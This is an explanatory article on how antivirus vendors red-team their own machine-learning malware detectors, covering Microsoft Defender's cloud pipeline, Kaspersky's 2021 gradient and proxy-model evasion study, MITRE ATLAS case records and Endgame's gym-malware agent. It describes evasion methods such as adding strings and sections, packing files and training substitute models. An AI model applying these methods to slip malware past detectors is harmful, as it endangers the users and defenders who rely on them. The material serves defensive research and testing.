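# How security vendors attack their own machine-learning detectors

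## What a vendor tests when it attacks its own detector

A malware detector sorts files into malicious and benign. Older detectors compare each file with a list of known threats. A machine-learning detector uses a model that engineers train on large collections of labelled files, and the model then scores unlabelled ones. Researchers have built such models for Windows programs since at least 2001. Security software vendors now also run them on e-mail, domain names and network connections.

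Malware authors have good reason to look for inputs that these models get wrong. Researchers at some vendors have done the same by attacking their company's own models, or models built to resemble them, and have published the results. How much a result shows about a customer's protection depends on which part of the detection system the researchers attacked and what they allowed themselves to know about it.

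### From a file to a verdict

A case from 2018 shows most of the parts of a machine-learning detector at work. Shortly before 1 a.m. on 3 February, a Windows 7 computer in North Carolina received a file carrying Emotet, a banking trojan. Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018) describes what happened next inside Windows Defender, the antivirus program that comes with Windows.

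The file was a PE file, the Windows format for programs, which contains a header, sections and tables that a detector can read without running the program. A static detector examines only those contents. Defender also emulated the program, working through its code in a simulation on the customer's own machine. It turned the resulting trace into features, which are measured properties of the input that a model receives as numbers. A small model of 20 decision trees then scored the features. Each tree applies a series of tests to them and produces a weighted vote for clean or malicious, and the votes add up to the score.

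The score was high, so Defender compiled a longer description of the file, including its behaviour in the simulation, its size, its number of sections, and fingerprints that come out alike for similar files. Defender sent that description to Microsoft's servers, where about 30 larger models ran in parallel, some of them with millions of features. An ensemble, which is a set of detectors whose outputs feed one verdict, combined their results with reputation data and lists of trusted files. At least nine of the cloud models identified the file as malware, and the reply reached the customer's machine in time to block it. Less than a minute after the first encounter, Defender also uploaded a copy of the file itself. Neural networks then examined its full contents and its behaviour during a detonation, which is a supervised run on an isolated machine.

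Microsoft's current guide to cloud protection describes much the same sequence, except that the customer's machine sends the description to the cloud when its local engines cannot reach a clear verdict. The machine may keep the file from opening until the cloud responds. If the description is not enough for a verdict, the cloud service can request the file itself. If the customer turns off cloud protection, only the local engines check the file.

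| Step | Where it runs |
|---|---|
| Reading or emulating the file, extracting features | Customer's device |
| Quick score from small models | Customer's device |
| Scores from larger models, using the description alone | Vendor's cloud |
| Combining scores with reputation data and trusted-file lists | Vendor's cloud |
| Full-file analysis and detonation, where needed | Vendor's cloud |
| Blocking or releasing the file | Customer's device |

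Other vendors split the work in a similar way. *AI under Attack*, a 2019 Kaspersky paper by Chistyakov and Andreev, describes the company's detector for Android phones, in which an agent on the phone collects a new app's features and a cloud model returns the decision.

The vendor decides in advance which features a customer's device will extract. According to Microsoft's *Machine learning vs social engineering* (2018), the company built its script and document detectors by analysing the full contents of hundreds of thousands of files of each type, selecting the features that described them best, and shipping that selection to customers' machines. An attacker who buys the product therefore also gets the feature extractor.

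### Thresholds and false alarms

The vendor picks a threshold, and the detector reports any input that scores above it as malicious. The detection rate is the share of malicious inputs that the detector reports, and the false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it reports.

Vendors aim for very low false positive rates because nearly everything on a customer's computer is benign. Suppose a detector scans ten million benign files and 1,000 malicious ones, and catches 900 of the malicious files. At a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, it also raises 100 false alarms, so nine alarms in ten are correct. At a rate of 1 in 100, it raises 100,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct and nobody would keep reading them. A single mistake can also do damage, since the product often acts without asking anyone. Kaspersky gives the example of a detector that removes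 a driver the operating system needs.

Keeping the false-positive rate low means missing some malware. Some benign programs resemble malware and some malware resembles ordinary software, so their scores overlap, and a threshold high enough to pass the odd-looking benign programs also passes the malicious files that score below it. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues, 2018) explains how this helps an attacker. If the score is the probability that a file is malicious and the threshold, η, is 0.9, a file that scores 0.85 passes, although the model rates it as far more likely malicious than not. The attacker only needs to get the score slightly below η, not make the malware look benign. This weakness would exist even if the model's probabilities were exactly right. Errors in the model add to it, because some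 files that should score above η will score below it.

An evasion figure therefore means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. A vendor could defeat almost any attack by lowering the threshold until the detector flagged half the software on the machine. The model Anderson and colleagues attacked caught about 90% of malware at a false positive rate of about 1%, a thousand times the rate in the example above.

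### Evasion and poisoning

Evasion means changing a malicious input so that an already trained detector classifies it as benign. A sample counts as evasive only if the detector caught it before the change and misses it afterwards. Anderson and colleagues therefore left out every file that their model had missed from the start, since including those would have inflated the attack's measured success.

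Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker plants data in the training set so that the next version of the detector makes the errors the attacker wants, whether false alarms or missed malware. This doesn't require a break-in, because vendors exchange samples and labels through shared feeds, and outsiders can submit files to some of them. Chistyakov and Andreev describe clean files that somebody had given traits of malware and submitted to services such as VirusTotal, which scans each file with dozens of vendors' engines. Once one engine wrongly flagged such a file, other vendors could copy the label, and similar clean files would set off false alarms around the world.

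MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes a related incident. Researchers at the antivirus company McAfee noticed a burst of uploads from a single ransomware family and found that someone had used a tool to produce variants of one file. Most of the variants would not run, but several vendors still classified them as the ransomware, and they ended up in the data used to train models to recognize that family.

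### What the attacker knows

Researchers classify attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its internal weights. If the model is a neural network, the attacker can compute the gradient, which shows how much a small change to each feature would raise or lower the score. The attacker then changes the features that lower the score fastest.

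In a gray-box attack, the attacker knows the features but not the model. Because the attacker can't compute the target model's gradients, they train a proxy model on the same features to imitate it, develop the attack against the proxy, and hope it also works on the target. Cloud detectors are susceptible to this approach because the feature extractor is on the customer's machine while the model is in the cloud. Kaspersky's researchers worked under roughly these conditions when they attacked one of the company's malware-detecting neural networks.

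A black-box attacker sees only the detector's output. A score shows the attacker whether each change helped, but a "malicious" or "benign" label gives no sign of progress until the attack succeeds. Terms vary between papers. Anderson and colleagues use "white-box" for an attacker who sees scores but knows nothing about the model's structure, which most others would call black-box.

Vendors often present the cloud as a defence in itself. Microsoft argues that attackers can test a local model in private for as long as they like, but must query a cloud model through the vendor's service, where the vendor can see them and react. Chistyakov and Andreev make the same argument and add that such probing would be slow and easy to detect. The argument has merit, but neither publication gives figures on how many queries an attack needs or how often the company has caught one. Keeping the model in the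 cloud also does little against a gray-box attacker, who does most of the work offline.

A vendor's researchers can have any level of access to the detector they ask for. In a black-box test, they choose not to use knowledge of its internals so that they can imitate an outsider. A white-box test, which uses that knowledge, comes closer to the worst case.

### Changing numbers and changing files

A model's only input is a set of numbers called features, and the quickest way to attack it is to change those numbers directly. This is called a feature-space attack, and it shows that some combination of numbers would get past the model, but not whether any working malware has that combination. Anderson and colleagues discuss such an attack on a neural network for Android apps. The model took 545,333 yes-or-no features. The attackers, who only added features, evaded it in 50% to 84% of cases depending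 on the network's design, but they never produced an app.

Whether an altered input still works depends partly on what kind of input it is. Almost any string of permitted characters can serve as a domain name, so an attack on a domain-name detector produces usable names almost automatically. Programs break much more easily. Malware often deliberately violates the rules of the PE format and relies on Windows to load the file anyway, so a tool that rewrites the file according to those rules can break it. Anderson and colleagues used only changes that should have left each program working, but when they ran ten of their evasive files in a virtual machine, only eight worked properly. The sample is small, but it shows that an evasion rate can include harmless files. A vendor can identify these by running every altered file in a sandbox and comparing its behaviour with the original's, which takes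 a lot of computing time.

### Four possible targets

When a vendor reports that it evaded "a detector", the detector may be the whole product, installed as a customer would have it and connected to the cloud, or a single production model tested on its own outside the product. It may also be a stand-in that the researchers built to resemble a production model, or a public model that anyone can download.

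A product's other layers can still catch an attack that evades one of its production models. In an ATLAS case from 2022, real attackers altered the logos of the brands their phishing pages imitated. The pages got past the model that looks for visual similarity to known brands, but other components of the same commercial system flagged them.

The product can also be weaker than its main model. In 2019, outside researchers at the firm Skylight Cyber found that Cylance's antivirus product had a secondary model whose favourable verdicts overrode those of the primary model. They got malware through by making the secondary model return a favourable verdict. Testing only the primary model would not have revealed the problem.

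A vendor that attacks a stand-in can't be sure that the real detector makes the same mistakes. Similar training data and similar accuracy make this more likely but don't guarantee it, since two models can both be right 99% of the time and be wrong about different files. Attacks do sometimes carry over. Researchers at Silent Break Security trained a copy of Proofpoint's e-mail filter, used the copy to work out which messages would score well, and got such messages past the live system. A vendor that tests only the stand-in has no such evidence that its attack works on the real detector.

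A public model resembles a deployed product even less, because its training data, features and threshold may all differ from any product's, and it has no supporting cloud service. Researchers sometimes try to get closer to real products by uploading their evasive files to VirusTotal and counting how many engines still flag them. Anderson and colleagues did this, but cautioned that the engines there do not represent the vendors' full detection platforms.

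Results on live systems also go out of date. Microsoft said in 2018 that it updated most of its cloud models daily, so an evasion that worked one day might have faced a different model the next.

### Red teams and the ATLAS catalogue

In computer security, a red team is a group that plays the attacker with the owner's permission. Some companies have a permanent red team for AI, such as Microsoft's AI Red Team, which built the attack tool Counterfit. At other companies, the detector's developers attack it themselves. Chistyakov and Andreev want red-teaming to be a key part of developing any security model. An entry that MITRE added to ATLAS in July 2026 describes a full exercise. The team agrees on its scope, rules and stopping conditions, carries out the attacks, reports each weakness to whoever is responsible for it, and tests again after the repair. According to the entry, teams should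 consider the complete system, including the people who work with it.

MITRE, an American non-profit, started ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) in October 2020. ATLAS lists attackers' aims, their techniques and possible countermeasures, together with case studies that break an attack into steps and match each step to a technique. Every case study names an actor and a target and is labelled either "incident", for an event in the wild, or "exercise", for a test. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) lists CrowdStrike, Fortinet and Microsoft among the 16 organisations that contributed to the phase of work ending in April 2026. It also reports a move to monthly releases and more than 20 new case studies, with much of the expansion covering language models and AI agents.

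Version 2026.07 of the ATLAS data file contains 68 case studies, and in three of them a vendor tests its own kind of detector. Two are from Palo Alto Networks, which sells network security products. In one, its researchers attacked a stand-in for the company's detector of malware traffic. The other is about detecting domain names that malware generates automatically. It lists the company's own detection module as the target, but according to the steps, the researchers attacked a publicly available model. Only in the third case, from Kaspersky, was the target one of the vendor's own models. In all three, a research team attacked a single model, which is much narrower than the exercise MITRE recommends.

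Microsoft tested its own products in three further cases: an internal service on its Azure cloud, a product for running AI on local devices, and a framework for building AI agents. None of the entries describes the target as a malware, spam or traffic detector. The Cylance and Proofpoint cases do involve detectors, but outsiders carried out those attacks.

The figure of three in 68 counts only published and submitted work, and vendors probably test their detectors more often than that. Microsoft's list of Defender's engines includes "adversary-hardened monotonic models", in which adding features to a file can never lower its malicious score. Microsoft evidently prepared Defender for evasion, but none of the company's ATLAS entries covers a test of Defender's detectors.

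## Kaspersky's gradient attack on a malware-detecting neural network

In June 2021 Kaspersky's machine-learning researchers published *How to confuse antimalware neural networks* on Securelist, the company's research blog. The article describes an attack on a neural network that detects malicious PE files. Academic researchers had evaded malware detectors before, but mostly public ones. Some had tried their altered files on VirusTotal's engines, but most security products combine machine learning with older methods, so when an engine missed a file, the researchers couldn't tell which part of the product had failed. Kaspersky's team wanted to know how well such attacks work against the machine-learning part of a vendor's own product.

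The researchers attacked a network they had built for the purpose, although they announced an attack on "our product anti-malware neural network models". They described their network as "similar to our product model". They knew the product model and had the company's data for training, and they used about 300 million files, half of them benign and half malicious.

Kaspersky's researchers ran a white-box attack, which assumed an attacker had extracted the model from the installed product, and a gray-box attack, which assumed the model ran in the cloud. They left out the black-box case, in which the company's servers also compute the features. They considered this setup the hardest to attack but impractical for checking every file, because of the traffic involved and legal limits on taking files from customers' machines.

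### What the network measures

The network is a static detector that receives four groups of features:

- **Header features** include the file's size on disk and in memory, and the number of functions it imports from other files or exports to them.
- **Section features** describe the blocks into which a PE file divides its code and data, such as how many there are and how large they are.
- **Section statistics** summarise the contents of those blocks. A byte histogram counts how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs, and entropy measures how evenly the values are spread. Compressed or encrypted data has high entropy.
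- **Strings** are pieces of readable text in the file, such as error messages and function names.

Kaspersky also counts emulation results as data a detector can use before a program runs, but this network did not use them.

Strings are awkward for a neural network, which needs an input of fixed length, because one file may contain a dozen strings and another fifty thousand. The researchers packed them into a Bloom filter, a row of bits that all start at 0. Several hash functions, which are fixed formulas that turn a string into a number, each pick a position in the row for every string in the file, and the bits at those positions become 1. Here is an invented example with ten bits and two hash functions:

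| String added | Positions chosen | Row afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | – | 0000000000 |
| "invoice" | 2 and 7 | 0100001000 |
| "printer" | 4 and 7 | 0101001000 |
| "calendar" | 4 and 9 | 0101001010 |

"Printer" switches on only one new bit, because "invoice" has already set bit 7. The row stays ten bits long however many strings are added, but it no longer shows exactly which strings the file contains. A string whose positions are 2 and 9 would appear present although nobody added it. Adding a string can switch bits on but never off.

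The researchers set the threshold so that the network wrongly flagged 1 benign file in 100,000, and at that setting it caught about 60% of the malware in their test collection. The setting was a thousand times stricter than the one in Anderson and colleagues' experiment.

### The attack loop

Engineers train a neural network by calculating how a small change to each of its weights would alter its output, and then adjusting the weights. An attacker with a copy of the trained network can keep the weights fixed and use the same kind of calculation to find how a small change to each feature would alter the score, which is the gradient of the score with respect to the features. Securelist credits this method to *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), an academic paper on attacking models through copies of them.

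Each round of the attack changes the features slightly and then corrects any values that no real file could have. With *F* as the network's malicious score, the update is:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{fix}\left(x_t - \varepsilon\,\frac{\partial F(x_t)}{\partial x}\right)$$

Here *x*ₜ is the file's list of features after *t* rounds, and ε is the step size. The minus sign means that the features move in the direction that lowers the malicious score. The function "fix" restores the constraints.

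Suppose the gradient for the number of sections is −0.3, meaning that more sections would lower the score, and ε is 2. The step raises a file's section count from 4 to 4.6. A section count must be a whole number, so "fix" rounds it to 5. The program then recalculates the score and gradient and repeats the process.

Most of the constraints exist to keep the malware working. The attack may add sections but must leave the existing ones unchanged, since they hold the malicious code. Sizes must stay between zero and a moderate maximum. The statistics must agree with one another, so the byte counts in the histogram of a 1,000-byte section have to add up to 1,000.

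Strings need separate treatment because each is represented by a bit, which can't change by a fraction. In each round, the attack switches on the one bit that would help most according to the gradient. It never switches a bit off, because text is easy to add to a program but hard to remove.

The loop is adapted from an attack on a different kind of network, one that reads a file's raw bytes. Kreuk, Barak and colleagues (2018) described that attack in *Deceiving End-to-End Deep Learning Malware Detectors using Adversarial Examples*. They added a block of fewer than 1,000 bytes to each file and adjusted its contents by gradient until the detector's score fell below 0.5. Gradient steps don't produce whole byte values, so they adjusted a continuous representation of the bytes and converted it to the nearest real bytes after the loop finished. About 99% of the altered files evaded the detector.

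Kaspersky's researchers moved the correction inside the loop and added more constraints. A correction at the end can push the score back above the threshold after the attack appears to have succeeded. When the correction is inside the loop, "fix" runs on every set of features before the program checks its score.

### What the white-box attack achieved

With all the features available to it, the attack removed about 89% of detections. This must be a share of the malware the network originally caught, since it caught only 60% of all the malware. Out of 100 malicious files, the network would catch 60 before the attack and about 7 after it, letting about 93 through.

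The researchers also ran more limited versions of the attack. The last column below applies their percentages to the same 100 files.

| What the attack changed | Detections removed | Files still caught, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 60 |
| All features | about 89% | about 7 |
| Strings only | 80% | 12 |
| Section statistics only | about 73% | about 16 |
| One averaged section for every file | 17% | about 50 |
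| Averaged sections from clusters | 25–30% | 42–45 |

Attacking through strings alone was nearly as effective as using all the features together. Removing strings from the model would not have solved the problem, because attacking through section statistics alone was also nearly as effective. The section attack worked best when it added seven sections.

To find out what the network was responding to, the team looked at which bits the attack switched on most often and traced them back to strings. Many came from ordinary software, such as text for menus and message boxes. The researchers then reversed the attack to make benign files look malicious, and the most common strings now included the names of functions for downloading files and reading other programs' memory. The researchers found both lists plausible. The network had learned real differences between benign and malicious programs,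 but anyone can fake those differences by adding text. The outsiders who bypassed Cylance's product in 2019 exploited the same weakness. According to Chistyakov and Andreev, they added strings from the main program of a popular online game.

### The search for a universal section

All these results except the last two in the table required a separate calculation for every malicious file. An attacker could avoid that work with a universal section, a single block of data that makes any malware look benign. The researchers tried to construct one by averaging the statistics of all the sections the attack had generated, but adding this average section removed only 17% of detections. They then sorted the generated sections into groups of similar ones and averaged each group, which removed 25% to 30%. They concluded that no universal section existed for their current version of the network.

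The experiment doesn't quite support that conclusion. Averaging is a crude way to look for such a section, and the researchers called it naïve. Two sections may fool the network for different reasons, and their average may not fool it at all. A stronger test would optimise one section against many files at once, but the team didn't report one.

Kreuk and colleagues got a much better result with a simpler method. They took a block of bytes that had let one file evade their detector and inserted it unchanged into other files, 75% of which then also evaded it. Their network was of a different type, with a threshold of 0.5 and a dataset of only about 18,000 files, so the figure may not apply to Kaspersky's. But it does show that reusable additions exist for some malware detectors.

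### Attacking through a proxy

For the gray-box test, the researchers trained proxy models, varying the number and size of the layers so that none had the target's exact design. They trained the proxies on files from a large collection that had not been used to train the target. But the proxies used the same features as the target, which an outsider would have to obtain by reverse engineering the product. Kaspersky's team did not need to do this.

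A proxy also needs a label for every training file, and the researchers tried two sources. One was the verdict of the full anti-malware product, which any customer can get by scanning the file. The other was the verdict of the target network alone, which is harder for an outsider to get because a product normally reports only its overall decision. The network caught only about 60% of the malware that the full product detected, so a proxy trained on the product's verdicts learns to flag many files that the network would miss.

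The team then ran the gradient attack on the proxies and tried the results on the target. The attack worked about as well as the white-box version but needed more steps, and Securelist reports that in some cases it worked better.

An attack calculated on the proxy can work on the target because both networks learned to separate the same kinds of files using the same measurements. Their weights differ, but they pick up many of the same associations. If menu text lowers the proxy's score, it probably lowers the target's as well. The proxy's gradient only approximates the target's, so part of each step is wasted, which would explain why the proxy attack needs more steps than the white-box attack. Its better results are harder to explain. The target may score some malware so close to the maximum that small changes barely affect the score, leaving the white-box attacker with almost no gradient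 to follow, while the proxy's less extreme scores still give a usable direction.

Researchers had seen this kind of transfer outside malware detection. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes how inputs made to fool one type of model also fool other types, so an attacker can train a substitute on labels obtained by querying the target. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacks developed on substitute models succeeded 96% of the time against a model hosted by Amazon and 89% of the time against one hosted by Google, after 800 queries to each.

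The gray-box result weakens the case Chistyakov and Andreev made for cloud models two years earlier, which relied on the vendor noticing an attacker's probing. An attacker with a proxy only needs to scan a large and varied collection of files, which looks much more like ordinary use than sending the cloud thousands of slightly different versions of one file. It is unclear how much scanning this takes, because Kaspersky did not publish the size of the collection or test how well a smaller one would work.

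The researchers also presumed that other companies' detectors have the same weakness. They had no access to those detectors and based this presumption on published attacks on public models and on studies of transfer in other fields. They added that ensembles of decision trees are also at risk, since other researchers had attacked them successfully.

### Defences that failed and one that partly worked

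The team tried several ways to protect the network, including defensive distillation, in which engineers train one network as usual and then train a second one on the first network's scores. A malicious file might then have a target value of 0.93 instead of the usual label of 1. This is supposed to make the second network's score less sensitive to small changes in the input, and so make gradient attacks harder. The distilled network was still easy to fool, which was not very surprising by 2021. *Malware Evasion Attack and Defense* (2019) had already cited work by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini showing that the method was ineffective.

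Next, the researchers added noise to the training data. They gave each file a random number of extra sections with statistics drawn from around the average, and they gave each bit in the Bloom filter a 5% chance of becoming 1. They hoped the network would learn to disregard irrelevant additions, but this was not effective either. A likely reason is that random additions are mostly harmless to the detector, while the attack selects the most harmful one available in every round. Even millions of random additions may include few that an attacker would choose.

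A third defence is meant to detect altered files without changing the network. It relies on dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some of the values passing between a network's layers to zero. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training. If they leave it on and score the same file several times, the scores differ slightly. Kaspersky's researchers found that the scores of evasive samples varied considerably more than those of the original malware. By flagging files whose scores varied a lot, they could catch about 50% of the evasive samples while also flagging about 10% of the originals.

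Among the 100 files above, this would recover about 27 of the 53 that got past the network. With the 7 that the network still caught, the detection rate would rise to about a third, compared with 60% before the attack.

The 10% is less serious than it seems, because the original files in this comparison were malware, and it doesn't matter if a detector flags malware for the wrong reason. A vendor needs to know how many benign files the method would flag, and Securelist gives no figure for that. If that share were also around 10%, it would be 10,000 times the false positive rate that the researchers had set for the network. They also didn't report what happens when an attacker knows about the defence and chooses changes that keep the scores steady.

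The researchers also recommended monotonic models, which would make an attack by addition impracticable, but they gave no test results for one.

The 2021 experiments did not include adversarial retraining, in which engineers add correctly labelled evasive samples to the training data. Kaspersky's *How to keep a business safe from attacks through AI's machine-learning*, a later article for business readers, recommends this method but also reports no results for it.

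### Whether the attack produced working malware

The procedure changes only the numbers that the network receives, although Securelist refers to adversarial files throughout. The researchers did not report building or running any altered programs. The 89% therefore comes from a feature-space attack, but its constraints bring it closer to real files than most such attacks.

A real string switches on several bits in the Bloom filter, one for each hash function, but Kaspersky's researchers switched on only the most useful bit in their attack. They wrote that ignoring the others had almost no effect on the outcome, but they published no comparison. Some of the ignored bits might have raised the score.

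Turning the feature values into a file would raise further difficulties, because the features depend on one another. Text added to switch on a bit also takes up space and changes the byte counts of the section that contains it, so an attacker could get one group of features right and make another wrong. The researchers stated that adding sections leaves a program working in most cases, which is plausible, since Windows would not normally execute an extra block that nothing refers to. Kreuk and colleagues had gone further by rebuilding actual files and comparing the programs' behaviour before and after the change, and they found no difference. Their task was easier in one respect, because their network read raw bytes and the attack therefore produced bytes that they could write into a file.

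Real files might still have fooled Kaspersky's network. An attack that succeeds 80% of the time on strings alone could lose some of that success in the conversion to real files and still work often. But nobody has published the success rate for working malware, and it could be well below 89%.

### How the ATLAS record describes the experiment

MITRE added the experiment to ATLAS in February 2022 and described it in stronger terms than Kaspersky had. The ATLAS entry lists the target as "Kaspersky's Antimalware ML Model" and describes an attack by the team on one of the company's models without white-box access. One of the listed steps is a test of the adversarial malware files against "the target antimalware solution". A reader would conclude that Kaspersky had gotten working malware past its own product.

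MITRE's summary goes further than Kaspersky's account supports. The researchers targeted a network resembling the product's and tested their altered samples on that network. They used the complete product only to label training files for the proxies. MITRE's summary also omits the white-box attack, which produced all the published percentages, and describes only the gray-box one.

Some of the confusion started with Kaspersky, whose researchers wrote both that they attacked "our product model" and that they built something similar to it. The company's later article for businesses also describes a team attacking "their own malware detection model". That phrase is accurate in the sense that Kaspersky built the model, but it could mislead readers into thinking that customers were using it.

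AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, has since repeated the stronger version by copying MITRE's description. It filed the case under the deployment stage of a model's life cycle.

### Kaspersky's case for layered protection

The researchers accepted that no known method protects a model against every adversarial attack, and that products which rely heavily on machine learning are vulnerable. They said Kaspersky's product doesn't depend on a single network because it also uses other models, detection rules, the behaviour of running programs, and statistics from the cloud. Human analysts examine the unclear cases.

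There is a good argument for this. The attack adds inert data to a file and leaves the malicious code alone, so the program should behave as before, and a detector that monitors behaviour should still recognise it. The experiment also offers some indirect support, since the full product caught many malicious files that the network missed, but those files were unaltered. Other static detectors in the product may rely on similar strings and statistics, so the same additions could mislead several of them at once.

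Securelist gives no figure for how many of the evasive samples the full product would have stopped. The researchers could hardly have measured this, because they had made lists of altered features, and a behavioural detector has to run a program. To test the claim, they would have had to build the files, confirm that they still worked, and scan them with the complete product.

In the Kaspersky article for businesses, Alexey Antonov, the company's lead data scientist, said that adversarial attacks were not yet happening on a large scale because they required skilled data scientists and a lot of effort. But he warned that if a product relied solely on machine learning, an attacker who fooled the algorithm once could use the same method for new strains of malware.

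### What Kaspersky has published since

Kaspersky has not published a comparable attack on one of its malware detectors since 2021. It did use poisoning to attack its own anti-spam model. Its researchers also described on Securelist how they entered a contest to evade seven phishing detectors from outside the company.

When Kaspersky presents a new detector, it reports how well the model performs on ordinary data. Securelist's *How we trained an ML model to detect DLL hijacking* describes three generations of a model that detects DLL hijacking, in which an attacker gets a legitimate program to load a malicious library in place of the genuine one. The third generation caught 80% of cases at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the same rate as in the 2021 experiment. In October 2025, Kaspersky's *Detecting DLL hijacking* announced that the model was available in the company's SIEM, a system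 that collects and analyses security records from across an organisation.

Before the release, Kaspersky tried the model on customers' systems through its managed security service. According to Securelist, the model detected several real incidents, and the testers checked that it did not raise too many false alarms and that it coped with unusual ways of loading libraries. They did not report trying to evade it, which would be a natural test because some of the model's features concern file names and locations, which an attacker can often choose.

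Kaspersky's general statements have changed little. Its current technology page, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Cybersecurity*, lists robustness against adversaries among the requirements that its models meet. The page repeats the 2019 paper's call for red-teaming and refers readers to that paper for details, but contains no test results. Kaspersky's recent publications on AI security deal with other systems. CNews' *«Лаборатория Касперского» выпустила руководство по безопасности ИИ-агентов через призму кибериммунитета* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company released a guide to securing AI agents.

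The 2021 article ends with a commitment to continue the research. Neither it nor the later publications identify a change to a shipped product resulting from the experiment, though Kaspersky may well have repeated the attack internally or changed its detectors because of it.

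## Endgame's open evasion environment and the public contests that followed

Kaspersky's method works only on models that supply a gradient, and the company's researchers did not report turning the results into files. Four years earlier, researchers at the American security company Endgame and the University of Virginia had avoided both problems by writing a program that alters real PE files and learns only from the detector's verdicts. They presented it at the Black Hat security conference in July 2017 and released the code as gym-malware. In *Evading Machine Learning Malware Detection*, Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2017) wrote that they built it to find a detector's weaknesses automatically and to produce evasive samples that engineers could add to the detector's training data.

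### Evasion as a game

Gym-malware uses reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation. Anderson's *Bot vs. Bot*, the slides for the Black Hat talk, explains the idea with the Atari game Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into rows of bricks. The agent takes the screen image as input, moves the paddle, and gets a point when a brick breaks. Because the point comes some time after the move that led to it, the agent needs thousands of games to learn which moves lead to points.

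In gym-malware, a game begins with a malicious file that the detector catches.

| Part of the game | In gym-malware |
|---|---|
| State | 2,350 numbers that describe the file in its current form |
| Move | One of about ten kinds of change to the file |
| Reward | 10 if the detector's verdict is "benign", otherwise 0 |
| End | Evasion, or ten moves without it |

The 2,350 numbers describe much the same properties as the features of Kaspersky's network. Some moves add material that the program never uses, while others rename parts of the file or remove its digital signature. The agent can also pack the file, which means compressing the program and attaching code that unpacks it at run time. All the moves are supposed to leave the malware's behaviour unchanged. The agent chooses only the kind of change, and details such as the name of a new section are random. This keeps the number of options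 small enough for the agent to learn.

A neural network estimates how much reward each move will eventually bring. The quantity it estimates is the return:

$$R_t = \sum_{i \ge 0} \gamma^i\, r_{t+i}$$

Here *r* is the reward after each move, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a move that evades the detector at once has a return of 10, and a move that leads to evasion two moves later has a return of 8.1. The agent therefore learns to prefer evading in fewer moves. It picks moves at random but favours those with high estimated returns, so it keeps testing alternatives.

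Anderson and colleagues limited games to ten moves for two reasons. Longer games make it harder to work out which move earned the reward. In early trials, longer games also led the agent to add one section after another, which sometimes worked but would make the tool's output easy to recognise.

### A target for demonstration

The researchers targeted a decision-tree model they had trained on 100,000 files. Given a randomly chosen malicious file and a randomly chosen benign one, the model would give the malicious file the higher score 99.3% of the time. Its trees test whether features exceed certain values, so a small change to a feature usually leaves the score unchanged. The model therefore has no useful gradient, and Kaspersky's method would not work on it directly.

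Results from gym-malware, a public test bench, are not evidence about MalwareScore, the static machine-learning detector that Endgame sold. Anderson's slides describe gym-malware's target as a demonstration model and call any resemblance to Endgame's own models "incidental". The 2017 paper calls it a "toy model".

The agent also had an advantage that an outsider would lack. It never saw the target model's internals or scores, but it received the same features that the model used to describe each file. Anderson and colleagues shared these features for convenience and expected this to make their results better than an attacker could achieve in practice.

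### The trained agent against random changes

The researchers trained four agents on different collections of malware, allowing each up to 50,000 changes. One collection was a broad selection from VirusShare, a public malware repository. The other three were ransomware, the Virut malware family, and BrowseFox adware. The researchers tested each agent on 200 files that neither it nor the target had seen, and compared it with a program that made at most ten random changes.

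| Malware | Evasion rate, trained agent | Evasion rate, random changes |
|---|---|---|
| VirusShare | 24% | 23% |
| Ransomware | 12% | 9% |
| Virut | 10% | 9% |
| BrowseFox | 19% | 18% |

With at most 200 files in each test, chance could easily produce a gap of three percentage points. But the agent beat random changes all four times, and the 2017 version, which allowed twenty moves, had also beaten them, by 16% to 13%. Training, which had taken 15 hours in 2017, probably helped a little.

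The near tie suggests that the evasion rate depended mostly on the available changes and the model's weaknesses, and very little on the attacker's skill. Packing was the most common successful change in three of the four collections for both the agent and the random program. The agent tended to evade detection in fewer changes, with a median of 1.5 per successful evasion on BrowseFox, against 2.5 for the random program. That would matter to an attacker who has to send every attempt to a vendor's cloud. A vendor testing its own model has no such limit and could find many of the same weaknesses with random changes, without training an agent.

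In the 2017 experiments, an agent given the detector's score after every change evaded detection 14% of the time, slightly less often than the agent given only verdicts. The researchers suspected that small improvements in the score had steered the agent away from changes that would have helped later. The difference is too small to show that hiding scores is pointless, and Anderson still advised vendors to hide them. He also urged them to attack their own models. When Endgame retrained its model on ransomware samples that had evaded it, the agent's success rate on new ransomware fell from 12% to 8%.

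### Broken files and VirusTotal counts

Two of the ten evasive files that the researchers ran did not work properly. The likely cause was the software library that takes apart and rebuilds PE files, which mishandles some unusual layouts. Legitimate programs also have such layouts, including PuTTY, a widely used tool for connecting to remote computers. PuTTY keeps instructions in a table that normally holds only references to functions, so rebuilding the table would also require repairs to the code. The researchers suggested starting only with malware that the library parses correctly.

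If the same share of all the evasive VirusShare files were broken, the agent's real evasion rate there would be about 19% instead of 24%. But ten files are too few for a reliable correction, because the true share of working files could plausibly be anywhere from just under half to nearly all.

The team also uploaded the altered files to VirusTotal. The table gives the median number of engines, out of 65, that flagged a file before and after the changes.

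| Malware | Trained agent | Random changes |
|---|---|---|
| VirusShare | 54 → 26 | 54 → 16 |
| Ransomware | 52.5 → 16.5 | 44.5 → 9.5 |
| Virut | 57 → 25 | 56.5 → 20 |
| BrowseFox | 49 → 18 | 49 → 21 |

The drops are large, but the warning that these engines are not the vendors' full products applies here. Some engines also recognise known files by their fingerprints, and any change to a file defeats that check, whether or not it would fool a machine-learning model. In addition, some of the altered files may have been broken.

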